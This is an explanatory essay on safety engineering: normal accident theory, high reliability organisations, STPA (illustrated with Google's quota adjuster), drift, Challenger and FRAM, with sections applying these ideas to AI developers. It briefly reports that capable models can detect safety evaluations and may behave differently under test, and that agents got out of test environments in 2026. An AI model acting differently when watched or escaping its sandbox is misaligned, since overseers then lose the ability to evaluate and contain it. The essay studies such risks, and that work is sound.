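Finally, these systems were less tightly coupled than they looked. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart and divide the sky into sectors that hardly affect one another, so they usually have time to correct a mistake. A sailor can safely abort a landing because the sky around a carrier is mostly empty. But Leveson and colleagues point out that at busy airports, pilots who aborted a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

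### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, compared high reliability theory with normal accident theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. His cases included the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, NORAD's warning system and the crash of a B-52 near Thule in 1968. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) reproduces the claims Sagan tested. High reliability theory holds that backups make a system safer and that organisations can learn from their mistakes. Normal accident theory holds that backups often cause accidents, that safety competes with other goals, and that people hide or rewrite what went wrong.

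Sagan found many reasons for concern. During the missile crisis, the United States went ahead with a previously planned test flight of an Atlas missile over the Pacific (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). In November 1979, a technician put a training tape into a live NORAD computer, which then displayed a full-scale Soviet attack. NORAD changed its procedures to keep such tapes off the main system, but less than seven months later a faulty computer chip caused another false warning.

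The bomber that crashed at Thule carried four nuclear bombs and was keeping watch over the radar station. The same duty had helped to end the false alarm of 1961, so a useful backup had also created a new danger.

Sagan concluded that normal accident theory fitted the evidence better. He added that people in such organisations reason with limited information and that groups within them protect their own interests. According to Borrie, for example, the US Air Force resisted extra safety devices for its warheads in the 1970s because it wanted to spend the money on new weapons.

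No nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident, though, and planned checks are part of the reason. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that in 1979 leaders decided against retaliation after satellite data failed to confirm the attack. The near misses could be evidence of luck or of robust defences, and the record is too short to tell which. Even if the chance of an accidental explosion were 3.7 per cent each year, there would be about one chance in twenty of eighty years without one.

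Sagan thought that people who expect nuclear weapons to stay safe indefinitely should have to prove it. That is a reasonable demand when the possible loss is so large, but it isn't evidence that an accident is inevitable.

### The case against both theories

Leveson and colleagues think Perrow was right about the dangers of complexity and coupling but wrong to assign them to whole industries, because they are properties of particular designs. Perrow puts space missions in the most dangerous cell of his grid, although spacecraft designers favour loose coupling. He admitted in a footnote that he might have placed systems on the grid using "a rough idea of the frequency of system accidents". If he did, the grid doesn't predict which systems will have accidents, because he used their past accidents to place them.

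The comparison of accident rates by Leveson and her colleagues is less convincing. They say that aircraft and nuclear weapons have good safety records despite being in Perrow's dangerous cell, while refineries and chemical plants have poor ones although manufacturing is in the safest cell. But Perrow separates chemical plants from most manufacturing and puts them in the dangerous cell. He also expects system accidents to be rare, so a low accident rate doesn't refute him. They are more convincing when they say that risk depends on what a system can release as well as how it works. A factory that makes toxic chemicals is more dangerous than one that makes teddy bears, however complex the teddy bear factory is.

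They also accuse both sides of confusing reliability with safety. High reliability research assumes that accidents won't happen if every person and part works reliably, and Perrow defines an accident as a kind of failure. Their counterexample is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999 even though every part worked as specified, as in the English batch reactor. The software treated normal signals from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut down the engines too early.

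This objection applies more strongly to high reliability research than to Perrow, who counts faulty design as a kind of failure and emphasizes interactions much as Leveson does. His larger mistake is to assume that safety measures nearly always add complexity. Designers can also replace a dangerous material, remove unnecessary connections or install an interlock, a device that blocks an action until it is safe. Such changes can move a system out of the dangerous cell, and Perrow accepts that most systems that began there have since become more linear or more loosely coupled. Over a long enough period, accidents may be inevitable for a particular design, but so is almost any other danger. How often accidents happen and how much damage they do matter much more.

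### AI on Perrow's grid

If coupling is a property of designs, we have to place particular uses of AI on the grid instead of AI as a whole. Frontier models are highly complex in almost any use. Their developers only partly understand how they work and must judge them largely by their outputs. Many products also rely on the same model, so one flaw can affect them all. Coupling varies much more. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice can think it over before acting, which puts the chatbot near the university. An agent that changes a company's live software without waiting for approval belongs nearer the nuclear plant. A model that only sorts letters into five trays for clerks to check is closer to the assembly line. Companies can therefore loosen the coupling with delays, approvals and ways to undo an action, even if they can't make the model much simpler.

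Maas (2018) applied Perrow's theory to AI in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises his reasons: AI systems are complex and opaque, they interact quickly, and their designers have competing objectives and are racing one another. It suggests making models easier to interpret and limiting their autonomy, speed and role in important social functions. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) adds that giving AI a broader role makes the whole system harder to understand, which should lead to more normal accidents.

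Complexity, opacity and speed fit Perrow's argument well, but competing objectives and races do not, because he thinks the purest system accidents happen without any pressure to produce. Such pressure makes small failures more common, but he regards many of the resulting accidents as preventable. A regulator might therefore prevent some accidents by slowing a race, but a system that would fail anyway needs a different design. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies Perrow's and Leveson's work to AI, and criticizes many approaches for confusing safety with better functionality and leaving responsibility to front-line developers or customers.

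### Do AI developers meet the conditions for high reliability?

Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that in high-risk uses, people and AI must function together as a high reliability organisation. Frontier developers would find this difficult because they lack most of the conditions that helped the organisations the Berkeley group studied.

**Stable technology.** Developers replace their leading models within months, and each new model can do things its predecessor could not. Heavy use reveals common faults faster than in most industries, but it reveals less about rare ones, and some of what developers learn may not apply to the next model. A carrier could cope with losing half its officers every year because the equipment stayed the same, but an AI company may have to learn how a new model behaves even if it keeps all its staff.

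**Rehearsed operations.** Developers attack their own models before release to find weaknesses, but this gives them little practice in responding to a serious incident. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) warns that incidents are detected too late and that response capacity "exists on paper only", though particular companies may still run good drills. Perrow would be suspicious of plans that nobody has practised. He cites the sociologist Lee Clarke's term "fantasy documents" for plans such as one to evacuate Long Island after a nuclear meltdown, which rested on unrealistic assumptions because nobody had experience of such an event. Rehearsal is also harder with AI because the most capable models can detect safety evaluations with high accuracy, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes, so they may behave differently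 in a test.

**Safety above output.** Several developers have delayed or restricted releases because of their own evaluations, so safety does sometimes take priority. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* objects that under their voluntary commitments, developers define safety, choose the tests and judge the results themselves. To say that they rank safety first, we would also need to know how often they released a model despite worrying results. Companies that compete to sell models have reasons to hurry that a peacetime aircraft carrier does not. NASA's leaders also said that safety came first, but before the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, they gave shuttle staff screensavers that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors examine whether a developer's culture actively looks for hidden weaknesses, which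 would be better evidence than its stated priorities.

Some practices could still transfer to AI. Because nobody depends on a new model before its release, a developer could let any employee halt the release, much as any sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing. Shutting down a model that a hospital already relies on is riskier, because it could disrupt patient care.

### Evidence that would separate the theories

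Perrow's theory predicts that among equally well-run organisations with similar hazards, those with complex, tightly coupled designs will have more system accidents. The Berkeley group's high reliability theory predicts that good practices will remove most of the difference. To test these predictions, researchers could rate the complexity and coupling of particular designs, and the quality of the organisations that run them, before looking at their accidents. This would be a better test than waiting for another crash or another safe decade, neither of which would settle the dispute. *Accidents, Normal* cites a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants and supported Perrow. This is stronger evidence than another near miss, although it covers only one industry.

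AI agents would make this kind of test easier, because companies could run the same model with different delays and approval rules and compare the rates of serious incidents. If incidents are independent, about three million actions without one would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they occur in fewer than one action in a million. Agents could perform that many actions quickly, but the results would be weak evidence about a catastrophe that needs much rarer conditions.

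OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in 2026 in which agents got out of test environments. Investigators would also have to establish how each incident began. An incident would support Perrow's argument if careful staff had faced a combination of failures they could not have foreseen, but it would be an ordinary preventable accident if someone had left a known gap open.

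## Safety as a control problem in STAMP and STPA

Perrow and the Berkeley group disagreed about whether good organisation can prevent accidents, but neither gave engineers a way to find the dangers in a particular design. Nancy Leveson's STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a set of assumptions about why accidents happen, is the basis for several methods for finding them. In STAMP, every system has safety constraints, which are limits on its behaviour that must hold to prevent hazards. An accident happens when the people, organisations and software responsible for these constraints don't enforce them, whether because a part broke or for some other reason.

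A constraint can look obvious once someone has written it down. In the English batch reactor, cooling water had to flow to the condenser whenever catalyst flowed into the reactor, so Leveson's rule for the software is that it must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. In older machinery, the physical parts imposed many of the limits. Software has few physical limits, so engineers must work out which ones it needs and build them in. Leveson calls this the "curse of flexibility".

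### Control loops and the levels above them

In a control loop, a controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback about what the process is doing. Leveson takes four conditions for control from Ashby: the controller must have a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to find out its state, and a model of it. A thermostat's process model needs little more than the current and desired temperatures, while an air traffic controller's needs the position of every aircraft in the sector, the required distances between them and the ways each could move next. Anyone who supervises an automatic controller also needs a model of the automation.

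Most controllers have other controllers above them. On an airliner, a computer operates the wheel brakes, the crew can override the computer, and air traffic controllers direct the crew. The airline, its regulators and the legislature are higher still. A legislature controls safety by passing laws and funding agencies, an agency by issuing regulations and certificates, and a company by setting policy and allocating money. Feedback travels back up through reports, audits, complaints and news of accidents.

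Leveson draws one hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it, with links between them. The manufacturer has to tell operators what its safety analysis assumed, and the operators have to report when an assumption no longer holds. The engineers who analysed early pacemakers, for example, assumed doctors would program them while an adult patient lay quietly in the doctor's office. Doctors later began to implant them in children, so the engineers needed to review their analysis.

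A line in such a diagram means that one party can send commands to another, not that the other will obey. To keep a flight safe, pilots may refuse an instruction from air traffic control. The upper levels can also be slow. A standard may take years to change, so when technology changes quickly, people at lower levels often have to add limits of their own.

### How control fails when nothing is broken

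Leveson groups the flaws in a control loop by where they occur. The controller may send the wrong commands, the commands may not take effect properly, or the feedback may be late, wrong or missing. All of these can happen even when every part works as its designers intended.

In 2012 a Tupolev airliner made a soft landing in a crosswind in Moscow. According to the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the aircraft's controls blocked the thrust reversers, as they should in flight. Thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards to slow the aircraft. The pilots expected them to work as usual and raised the engine power to stop sooner, which would have been right with the reversers open. Because they were closed, the extra power pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

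A controller can also go wrong by assuming that its last command worked. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a design for showing closed roads on Google Maps. An outside supplier sent lists of closures, and a program compared each new list with the previous one and passed on only the differences. Suppose the command to close 25th Street never took effect. The street would still be on the next list, so the program would find no change and Maps would keep showing the street as open. The lost command is a fault, but the design made its effect permanent because the program would not resend the command. Google's engineers found the flaw before it caused an incident and changed the design so that the program also received the closures that Maps was showing.

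Where two controllers share a job, each may leave it to the other. In 1994 American fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The officer who tracked aircraft thought her area ended at the 36th parallel, while the controller for the area north of it thought the officer was tracking aircraft there too. An Army base controlled the helicopters and an Air Force base controlled everything else in that airspace, so the nearest commander over both was far above the people who needed to talk to each other. Leveson also cites a study of the steel industry by the psychologist Jacques Leplat, which found that 67 per cent of incidents with material damage occurred in areas where activities overlapped, although these were a small part of the total area.

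Missing feedback can be hard to notice because people adapt to its absence. At the University of Graz, the rudder pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although identical pedals lasted well in real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as the aircraft comes to a stop. The simulator didn't reproduce the dip, so pilots pressed the pedals harder and for longer. Leveson and Thomas recommend changing the software to show the dip, rather than buying stronger pedals or training the pilots to be gentler.

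### Risk without probabilities

Engineers usually measure risk by combining the probability of a failure with the harm it would do. Leveson instead defines risk by "the power of the controls to enforce the safety constraints". Her main reason is that software doesn't have a failure rate the way a valve does. Early in a project, engineers also have no detailed design to calculate from, and records from older systems may not apply to a new one.

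Calculated failure rates can also be badly wrong. The manufacturer of one airliner's lithium-ion batteries estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A system for clearing smoke didn't help because the battery malfunction had also cut its power.

Even a correct failure rate may be impossible to confirm. Leveson and Thomas quote an aviation guideline with a sample requirement that total loss of wheel braking, during landing or an abandoned take-off, must occur on fewer than five flights in ten million. To show this from experience with 95 per cent confidence, an airline would need about six million flights without one such loss.

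A serious drawback of Leveson's definition is that the power of a control has no unit. An engineer with money for either a second sensor or better training can't use the definition to calculate which would prevent more deaths. A regulator can't use it to compare a new plant with an old one, or to check whether the plant meets a numerical limit on risk. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking dangers by the losses they could lead to, but ranking by severity alone would put a danger with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a death above one that wrecks a vehicle every week. A 2023 report from VTT, a Finnish research centre, treats ranking the results as an extension to the basic method.

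Leveson's case against estimating probabilities is strongest for new software, where any estimate would be mostly guesswork. It is weaker for valves and sensors with long records, and for systems that have run long enough for engineers to count their errors. Engineers using STAMP can still use probabilities where they are reliable.

### STPA and Google's quota adjuster

Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for hazards before an accident happens. They can begin when a system is still an idea and refine the analysis as the design develops. An accident at Google illustrates the method's four steps.

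Google gives many of its internal services a quota of computing resources. If a service consistently uses less than its quota, an automated program reduces the quota to save resources. In 2021 this quota adjuster caused a significant outage by setting a critical service's quota far below what it was using. Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss describe the incident in "The Evolution of SRE at Google", an article for the computing association USENIX. They don't name the service and give only part of the analysis, but the rest is easy to infer.

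In step 1, analysts identify losses and hazards. The main loss here is that people can't use a Google service. The hazard is that a service has, or is due to have, less quota than it needs. "Due to have" covers a wrong reduction that is waiting to take effect, which the more obvious wording would leave out. Analysts invert each hazard to get a constraint, so here no service may be in this state. They can add a constraint for when prevention fails: if a wrong reduction is pending, someone must detect it and cancel it before it takes effect.

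A hazard should describe the whole system. "The usage data are wrong" is a possible cause of the hazard, and including it at this stage would draw attention away from other causes. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and avoiding the word "unsafe", which doesn't specify what to prevent.

In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, which consists of the controllers, their commands and their feedback. The adjuster sends reductions to the quota system, which limits what the service can use, and the quota system returns figures for current use. The engineers above the adjuster can cancel a reduction, but only if they know that one is pending. The drawing would have shown that they did not receive this information.

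**In step 3, analysts identify unsafe control actions.** These are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context, or the absence of a command that the context requires. Context matters because the same command can be appropriate in another situation. The adjuster, for example, is meant to reduce the quota of an idle service. Analysts consider each command in four forms and turn every unsafe action into a constraint on the controller.

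| Form | Unsafe control action | Constraint on the adjuster |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | It leaves an idle service's quota alone when other services have run short | It must release unused quota when other services need it |
| Given when harmful | It reduces a quota below what the service needs | It must not reduce a quota below what the service currently needs |
| Mistimed or out of order | It reduces a quota just before a planned rise in traffic | It must check for planned rises before it reduces a quota |
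| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It goes on lowering a quota in stages after use has begun to rise | It must stop lowering a quota as soon as use rises |

Only the entry about reducing quota below what the service needs comes from Google's account; the other entries are illustrations. Stopping too soon or continuing too long applies only to commands that last for some time, so that row would be empty for a single reduction. The first row also requires another hazard, that services run short because others hold quota they don't use. If an unsafe action doesn't fit any hazard on the list, the analysts may have missed one.

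Analysts assume the worst case, so they keep an unsafe action on the list even when a safeguard exists. Google, for example, held each large reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene if it was wrong. The accident happened anyway, and an analyst who had crossed the harmful reduction off the list because of the delay would have missed it.

In **step 4**, analysts identify loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could come about or how a correct command could still end in a hazard. They look for four causes. The adjuster may follow a bad rule, such as one that ignores a service's busiest hour, or it may receive wrong feedback. The quota system may never receive a command, such as one to restore a quota, or it may receive the command and apply it wrongly.

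Wrong feedback caused the outage. Several programs collected the usage data, and a complicated calculation combined it. Google's engineers had worked hard on the adjuster's rule for setting quotas but understood this calculation less well. In 2021 the calculation produced the wrong figure for a critical service, so the adjuster computed a new quota far below what the service was using. Google's system then delayed the reduction for several weeks without alerting anyone. The hazard was present throughout the delay, and the outage began after the reduction took effect. Making the adjuster more reliable would not have helped, because it worked as its designers intended.

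Each scenario becomes a requirement. The usage figure can be wrong, so the adjuster must not act on it when other evidence contradicts it, such as when the figure shows almost no use but the service is answering thousands of requests. The engineers may not know about a reduction, so the system must send the service's owners the old quota, the new quota and the current use while they still have time to cancel. A stricter requirement would block any large reduction until a person approved it. That would be safer if nobody answered the notice, but it would slow the many reductions that are correct.

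Testers can check these requirements by feeding the adjuster a false reading and seeing whether it holds back and whether the owners are notified. Analysts also record which scenario, unsafe action, hazard and loss each requirement comes from, so an engineer who later wants to remove the notices as clutter can see what they are for. Falzone and Treynor Sloss don't list Google's fixes, but they report that these were in other parts of the system, some of which had seemed unrelated to the adjuster.

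The USENIX article shows how STPA explains such an accident, but it is weak evidence that STPA would have predicted this one, because it doesn't make clear whether the engineers analysed the adjuster before or after the outage.

*Google blames Gmail, YouTube outage on error in user ID system* (Bergen and Grant, 2020) reports a very similar outage, which made Gmail, YouTube and other services unavailable in December 2020. According to Google's explanation, quoted in SecurityWeek, the company had registered its User ID Service with a new quota system in October but left parts of the old system in place, and these reported the service's use as zero. When a grace period ended, the automated system reduced the quota. Google already had checks against unintended changes, but they didn't cover a reading of zero. A loss scenario needs this level of detail, because "usage data wrong" wouldn't have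 led anyone to look for leftovers from the old system.

### CAST for accidents that have happened

CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory, applies STAMP to past accidents. Investigators identify the hazard and the constraints that should have prevented it, then examine the physical safeguards and work upwards through the control structure. For each controller, they establish what it was responsible for, what it did, what its process model contained, and why its actions seemed reasonable at the time. Leveson's analysis of the Moerdijk accident covered controllers from the operators up to the government inspectors, who mainly checked that Shell had the right documents.

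Leveson separates the events of an accident, the conditions that directly allowed them, and the systemic reasons for those conditions. At Google, the event was the reduction in quota, and the conditions were a wrong usage figure and a delay that nobody knew about. Finding the systemic reasons would require knowing who was responsible for the accuracy of the usage data and why reviewers accepted a delay for human intervention without a way to alert a human, which the published account doesn't cover. Leveson thinks that identifying systemic reasons prevents the most accidents, because the same weakness usually affects many parts of an organisation.

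CAST is meant for learning, and Leveson doubts that STAMP will be much use in lawsuits because it doesn't assign blame to a particular person or group. STAMP also doesn't measure how much each factor contributed. She reports that her team easily ranked its recommendations after analysing accidents, but another team could rank the same recommendations differently. Google uses CAST to improve its reviews of incidents, including one in which Google Maps showed the wrong names for cities.

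### Deliberate attacks

An attacker can cause a hazard through the same control loop as an accident. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists a separate tutorial on STPA-Sec, a security version of the method. The 2018 handbook includes security in ordinary STPA and leaves the control structure and the search for unsafe control actions unchanged. In step 4, analysts also consider whether someone could fake, alter, intercept or block each command and feedback signal, or plant a flaw in the controller's rules. For example, an attacker might send false wheel speeds to an aircraft's brake computer, or flood its network so that the command to brake never arrives.

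At Google, an attacker who could lower the reported usage of a service might get it shut down without touching the service. Comparing the figures with a second measurement would catch many honest mistakes, but an attacker who knows about the comparison can try to falsify both. Analysts therefore have to treat every new defence as a possible target and go through the scenarios again. Leaving out probabilities matters less here than it does for worn valves, because past frequencies are a poor guide to an opponent who can choose when and where to attack.

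### Where analysts must use judgement

The Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* describes STPA as a human-driven process. The steps guide where analysts look, but what they find depends on choices they must make themselves.

The people with a stake in the system first have to decide which losses count, and they may disagree. If Google counted only outages, the safest adjuster would be one that never reduced a quota, and the waste would not appear in the analysis. The system boundary matters just as much. Leveson and Thomas recommend including whatever the designers have some control over, but a team working only on the adjuster might treat the usage data as another team's responsibility.

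Analysts also choose how much detail to show. Leveson and Thomas advise starting with a simple diagram, since one with every button and cable is too hard to follow. A single arrow labelled "current use" is a sensible start, but it leaves out the collectors and the calculation that went wrong at Google, so analysts have to notice which arrows need more detail. Some mistakes do little harm. For example, analysts who mislabel a command as feedback should still find the same problem when they examine the feedback in step 4.

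Finding the contexts in step 3 is harder. Leveson and Thomas describe the four forms of unsafe control action as "provably complete", which is plausible because a command is either given or not, and one that is given can be wrong only in its content, timing or duration. But a complete list of forms doesn't ensure that analysts will think of every context in which a command is dangerous. An analyst who doesn't know about a planned rise in traffic won't write the third row of the table. A team can discuss the adjuster's one main command at length, but an AI agent that writes and runs its own programs has no short list of commands to go through.

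In step 4, analysts must also decide when an explanation goes deep enough. Klein and colleagues give the example of an engineer who doesn't restore the previous version of a service even though the new one is returning errors. "The engineer didn't act" only restates the problem. A useful scenario is that two teams share responsibility for responding to alerts, and the engineer wrongly thinks a colleague from the other team is on duty. Analysts could also examine how managers drew up the rota and why nobody noticed the confusion, but at some point they have to stop investigating and fix the problem.

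*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers spot gaps. This should make two teams' results easier to compare, but it can't reveal facts that neither team knows, such as that part of an old quota system is still running.

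## Drift, everyday variation and resilience

An STPA describes a system as it was at the time of the analysis. People keep changing the system afterwards, and its safeguards may weaken as they do. Drift is the gradual loss of safety margin through many small changes, each reasonable at the time.

The pesticide plant at Bhopal, India, which released a cloud of toxic gas in 1984, is an extreme case of drift. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) describes how the plant was losing money and its owner, Union Carbide, ordered cuts. The plant turned off the refrigeration unit that kept the chemical cool, then raised the threshold of the temperature alarm to match, which removed the early warning. It also reduced maintenance and left critical jobs empty when someone called in sick. An audit two years before the accident had listed most of the practices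 that led to it, but nobody made sure the plant corrected them.

### Rasmussen's boundaries

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who helped bring systems thinking to safety, gave the best-known explanation of drift in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997). He pictures work as moving around a space with three boundaries: the point where the company goes bankrupt, the point where staff have more work than they will accept, and the point where the work is no longer safe. Managers push towards lower costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers push towards less effort to avoid overload. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the safety boundary. People also keep trying small variations in how they do things, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, and this gives them many chances to find cheaper and easier ways to work.

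People who work in a hazardous plant rarely notice that they are nearing the limit of safe operation, because the plant has several layers of defence and nothing happens when one of them lapses. What one person can safely do also depends on which defences other people have already let lapse.

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. Rasmussen traces the accident to decisions made in separate departments and companies. The ship was less stable because the shipyard had added equipment, haulage companies routinely overloaded their lorries, and the ferry carried too many passengers. Managers had also moved the ferry to Zeebrugge, where the crew had to change their docking procedure, and were putting the crew under time pressure. Each decision was reasonable from the local point of view, but nobody was in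 a position to see their combined effect. Rasmussen concludes that if one final mistake had not triggered such an accident, another probably would have.

Rasmussen is sceptical of two common remedies, wider safety margins and safety campaigns. People tend to use up a wider margin, as drivers may do when they get better brakes. Campaigns counter cost pressure only while they last. He prefers to make the boundary visible and let people practise near it, which may also be more efficient than demanding a huge margin that will erode anyway.

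Rasmussen's model is plausible, but managers can't use it to measure how close a ferry is to the boundary of safe operation. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned it into a computer simulation that reproduces the drift toward that boundary. The simulation shows that the idea is coherent, but because it is built on Rasmussen's assumptions, it can't show that real companies behave that way. His cases also all ended in disaster. To know how dangerous cost-cutting is, we would need to know how many companies cut costs just as much and had no accident.

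### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven crew members died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem back to 1977, when a test by the contractor, Thiokol, showed that pressure made the joint open when it should have closed. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", but Thiokol did not think the test proved much, and the design stayed the same.

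Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one. After more damage in early 1984, Thiokol calculated that the gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches, while a laboratory test showed that a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. The difference of 0.005 inches became the "safety margin" that justified further flights, and damage up to a certain depth was now considered normal.

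A leak test meant to keep the joints safe probably made damage more likely. Technicians forced air into the joints, which could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings. Only one of the main booster joints had shown damage in the first nine flights. NASA then raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, and more than half of the later missions had damage in these joints. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol had identified the likely connection by April 1984, but NASA kept using the high pressure.

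The night before Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold could stiffen the seals, but managers at Thiokol and NASA rejected a delay, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* says that the engineers lacked the data to persuade them. The commission's list of earlier flights would have helped. All four launches with joints below 65°F (18°C) had left burns, soot or heat marks on the seals, compared with ten of the 19 warmer launches whose boosters NASA could inspect. The coldest joint on those flights had been at 53°F, and Challenger's was at 31°F, just below freezing.

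In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains that NASA's normalisation of deviance was possible because the warnings did not look like warnings at the time. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by one with less. Others seemed too unusual to recur, and warnings that did recur came to look like proof that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the damage was tolerable. NASA also had to keep to its schedule to secure money from Congress, so it stopped flights for obvious threats but not for long studies of ambiguous ones.

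The commission blamed managers for not passing bad news upwards. Vaughan replies that everyone at the agency knew about the O-rings, and that senior officials misjudged the risk because they depended on the project's own engineers for the analysis, which she calls structural secrecy. The record partly supports both views. The ring burned in 1981 was not reported at the top-level review before the next flight, though the commission says it should have been. But NASA headquarters signed a waiver in 1983 for a joint that officially had no reliable backup, and in 1984 officials at the top-level review were told about the new damage and approved the next flight anyway.

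After losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, NASA replaced managers, changed its rules and improved its tracking of faults. In 2003 a piece of foam insulation fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia, after years in which foam had struck shuttles without destroying one. Vaughan argues that the reforms did not remove the outside pressure on NASA, and that the new safety office never received the direct authority that the Challenger commission had asked for.

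In *Drift into Failure* (2011), Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, made drift into a general theory. He argues that scarce resources and competition push organisations towards danger in steps too small to alarm anyone, and that regulators often help by approving each step. One of his examples is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000 when a badly worn screw in the tail gave way. The manufacturer had originally recommended greasing the screw every 300 to 350 flight hours. Over the years the interval grew to about 2,550 hours through a series of extensions, none of which looked reckless on its own.

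Drift is much easier to see after an accident than before one. Cook, a physician, points out in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems always run with some of their parts broken, and that knowing the outcome makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. If investigators would find neglected maintenance and bent rules at almost any hospital or airline, finding them after an accident doesn't show that they caused it.

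### Everyday variation and FRAM

Cook also stresses that people keep these broken systems going by adapting from moment to moment. Resilience engineering, a field that developed in the 2000s, studies this ability to keep working under changing conditions. It distinguishes work as imagined, which is what managers and procedures describe, from work as done. Rasmussen had already observed that people never follow instructions to the letter, because the people who write them can't foresee every situation. Civil servants even use strict rule-following as a way to strike without walking out.

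Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, built the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) on this idea. Analysts list the functions, or things that must be done, in a piece of work and describe each by six aspects. They then ask how each function's output normally varies, for example by coming early or being imprecise, and trace where that output goes. It may be a precondition or resource for another function, so variation can spread from one function to the next.

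*Developing Leading Safety Indicators using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method* applies FRAM to road tankers that deliver hazardous materials to storage tanks. A simplified, invented delivery of this kind shows how the method works:

| Aspect | Meaning | Pumping a load into the storage tank |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What the function acts on or what starts it | A full tanker at the gate |
| Output | What it produces | Liquid in the storage tank |
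| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The tank has room for the load |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | A driver, a hose and a pump |
| Control | What guides or limits it | The unloading procedure |
| Time | When it must happen or how long it may take | A delivery slot at 10:00 |

The procedure tells the operator to read the tank's gauge just before pumping. The gauge is on the other side of the site, so in practice he reads it at 06:00 and estimates how much room there will be when he pumps. Today the tank has room for 13 cubic metres at 06:00. The plant normally uses 1 cubic metre an hour, so there should be room for 17 when he pumps at 10:00. The tanker brings 15, which leaves 2 to spare.

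Suppose that the plant runs slowly and uses only 0.75 cubic metres an hour, that the tanker comes an hour early, or that the depot sends 16 cubic metres. With any one of these changes, the delivery fits with 1 cubic metre to spare, and it still fits with any two. If all three happen on the same morning, the tank has room for 15.25 cubic metres, the driver pumps in 16, and 750 litres overflow. Nothing broke, and everyone involved had done much the same thing many times before. Hollnagel calls this functional resonance.

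An STPA analyst could also have found this hazard by listing "the driver pumps when the tank lacks room" as an unsafe control action. FRAM has the advantage of leading the analyst to find out why the operator reads the gauge early. But it is harder to use on most work, where such convenient numbers aren't available. Ten functions that can each vary in only one way allow 1,024 combinations, and analysts have to judge which ones matter.

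### The quarrel over Safety-II

Hollnagel later contrasted two approaches to safety. The usual approach, which he called Safety-I, aims to ensure that as little as possible goes wrong. Safety-II aims to ensure that as much as possible goes right, by studying ordinary successful work as well as accidents.

In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) calls this "a giant step backward". She says Safety-I is a straw man she doesn't recognise from 40 years in the field. For example, Hollnagel writes that the usual methods assume designers can foresee everything that might go wrong, but engineers routinely talk about "unknown unknowns". She accuses him of confusing workplace safety, such as preventing falls, with the safety of engineered systems, and of relying on operators to be flexible when designers should have built flexibility into the whole system. She thinks this would cause unnecessary deaths.

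Safety-II was never meant to replace the older methods, which partly answers this criticism. In a 2015 white paper, Hollnagel, Robert Wears and Jeffrey Braithwaite recommended combining the two, and Leveson herself complains that Hollnagel spends 200 pages attacking current practice and then advises people to continue it. A supporter could add that an organisation that investigates only accidents won't learn about the tanker operator's shortcut until it causes a spill.

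Leveson is right that Hollnagel caricatures engineers, and her point about design is important because a cut-off valve would protect the tank better than an alert driver. She is less convincing when she rejects his claim that safety competes with productivity. Preventing accidents usually pays in the long run, but she writes in her own 2015 paper that safeguards weaken because of "conflicting goals and tradeoffs". At Bhopal, the refrigeration unit cost money every day, while the accident it might have prevented had not yet happened.

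### Watching the assumptions

If drift is gradual, it should be possible to notice it in time. Leading indicators are warning signs that appear before an accident. Companies have mostly looked for general ones, such as overdue maintenance or the number of small leaks, but these can mislead. The leak rate at Moerdijk was falling before the explosion. NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month for the shuttle before it lost Columbia, and Leveson reports that none of them helped predict the loss.

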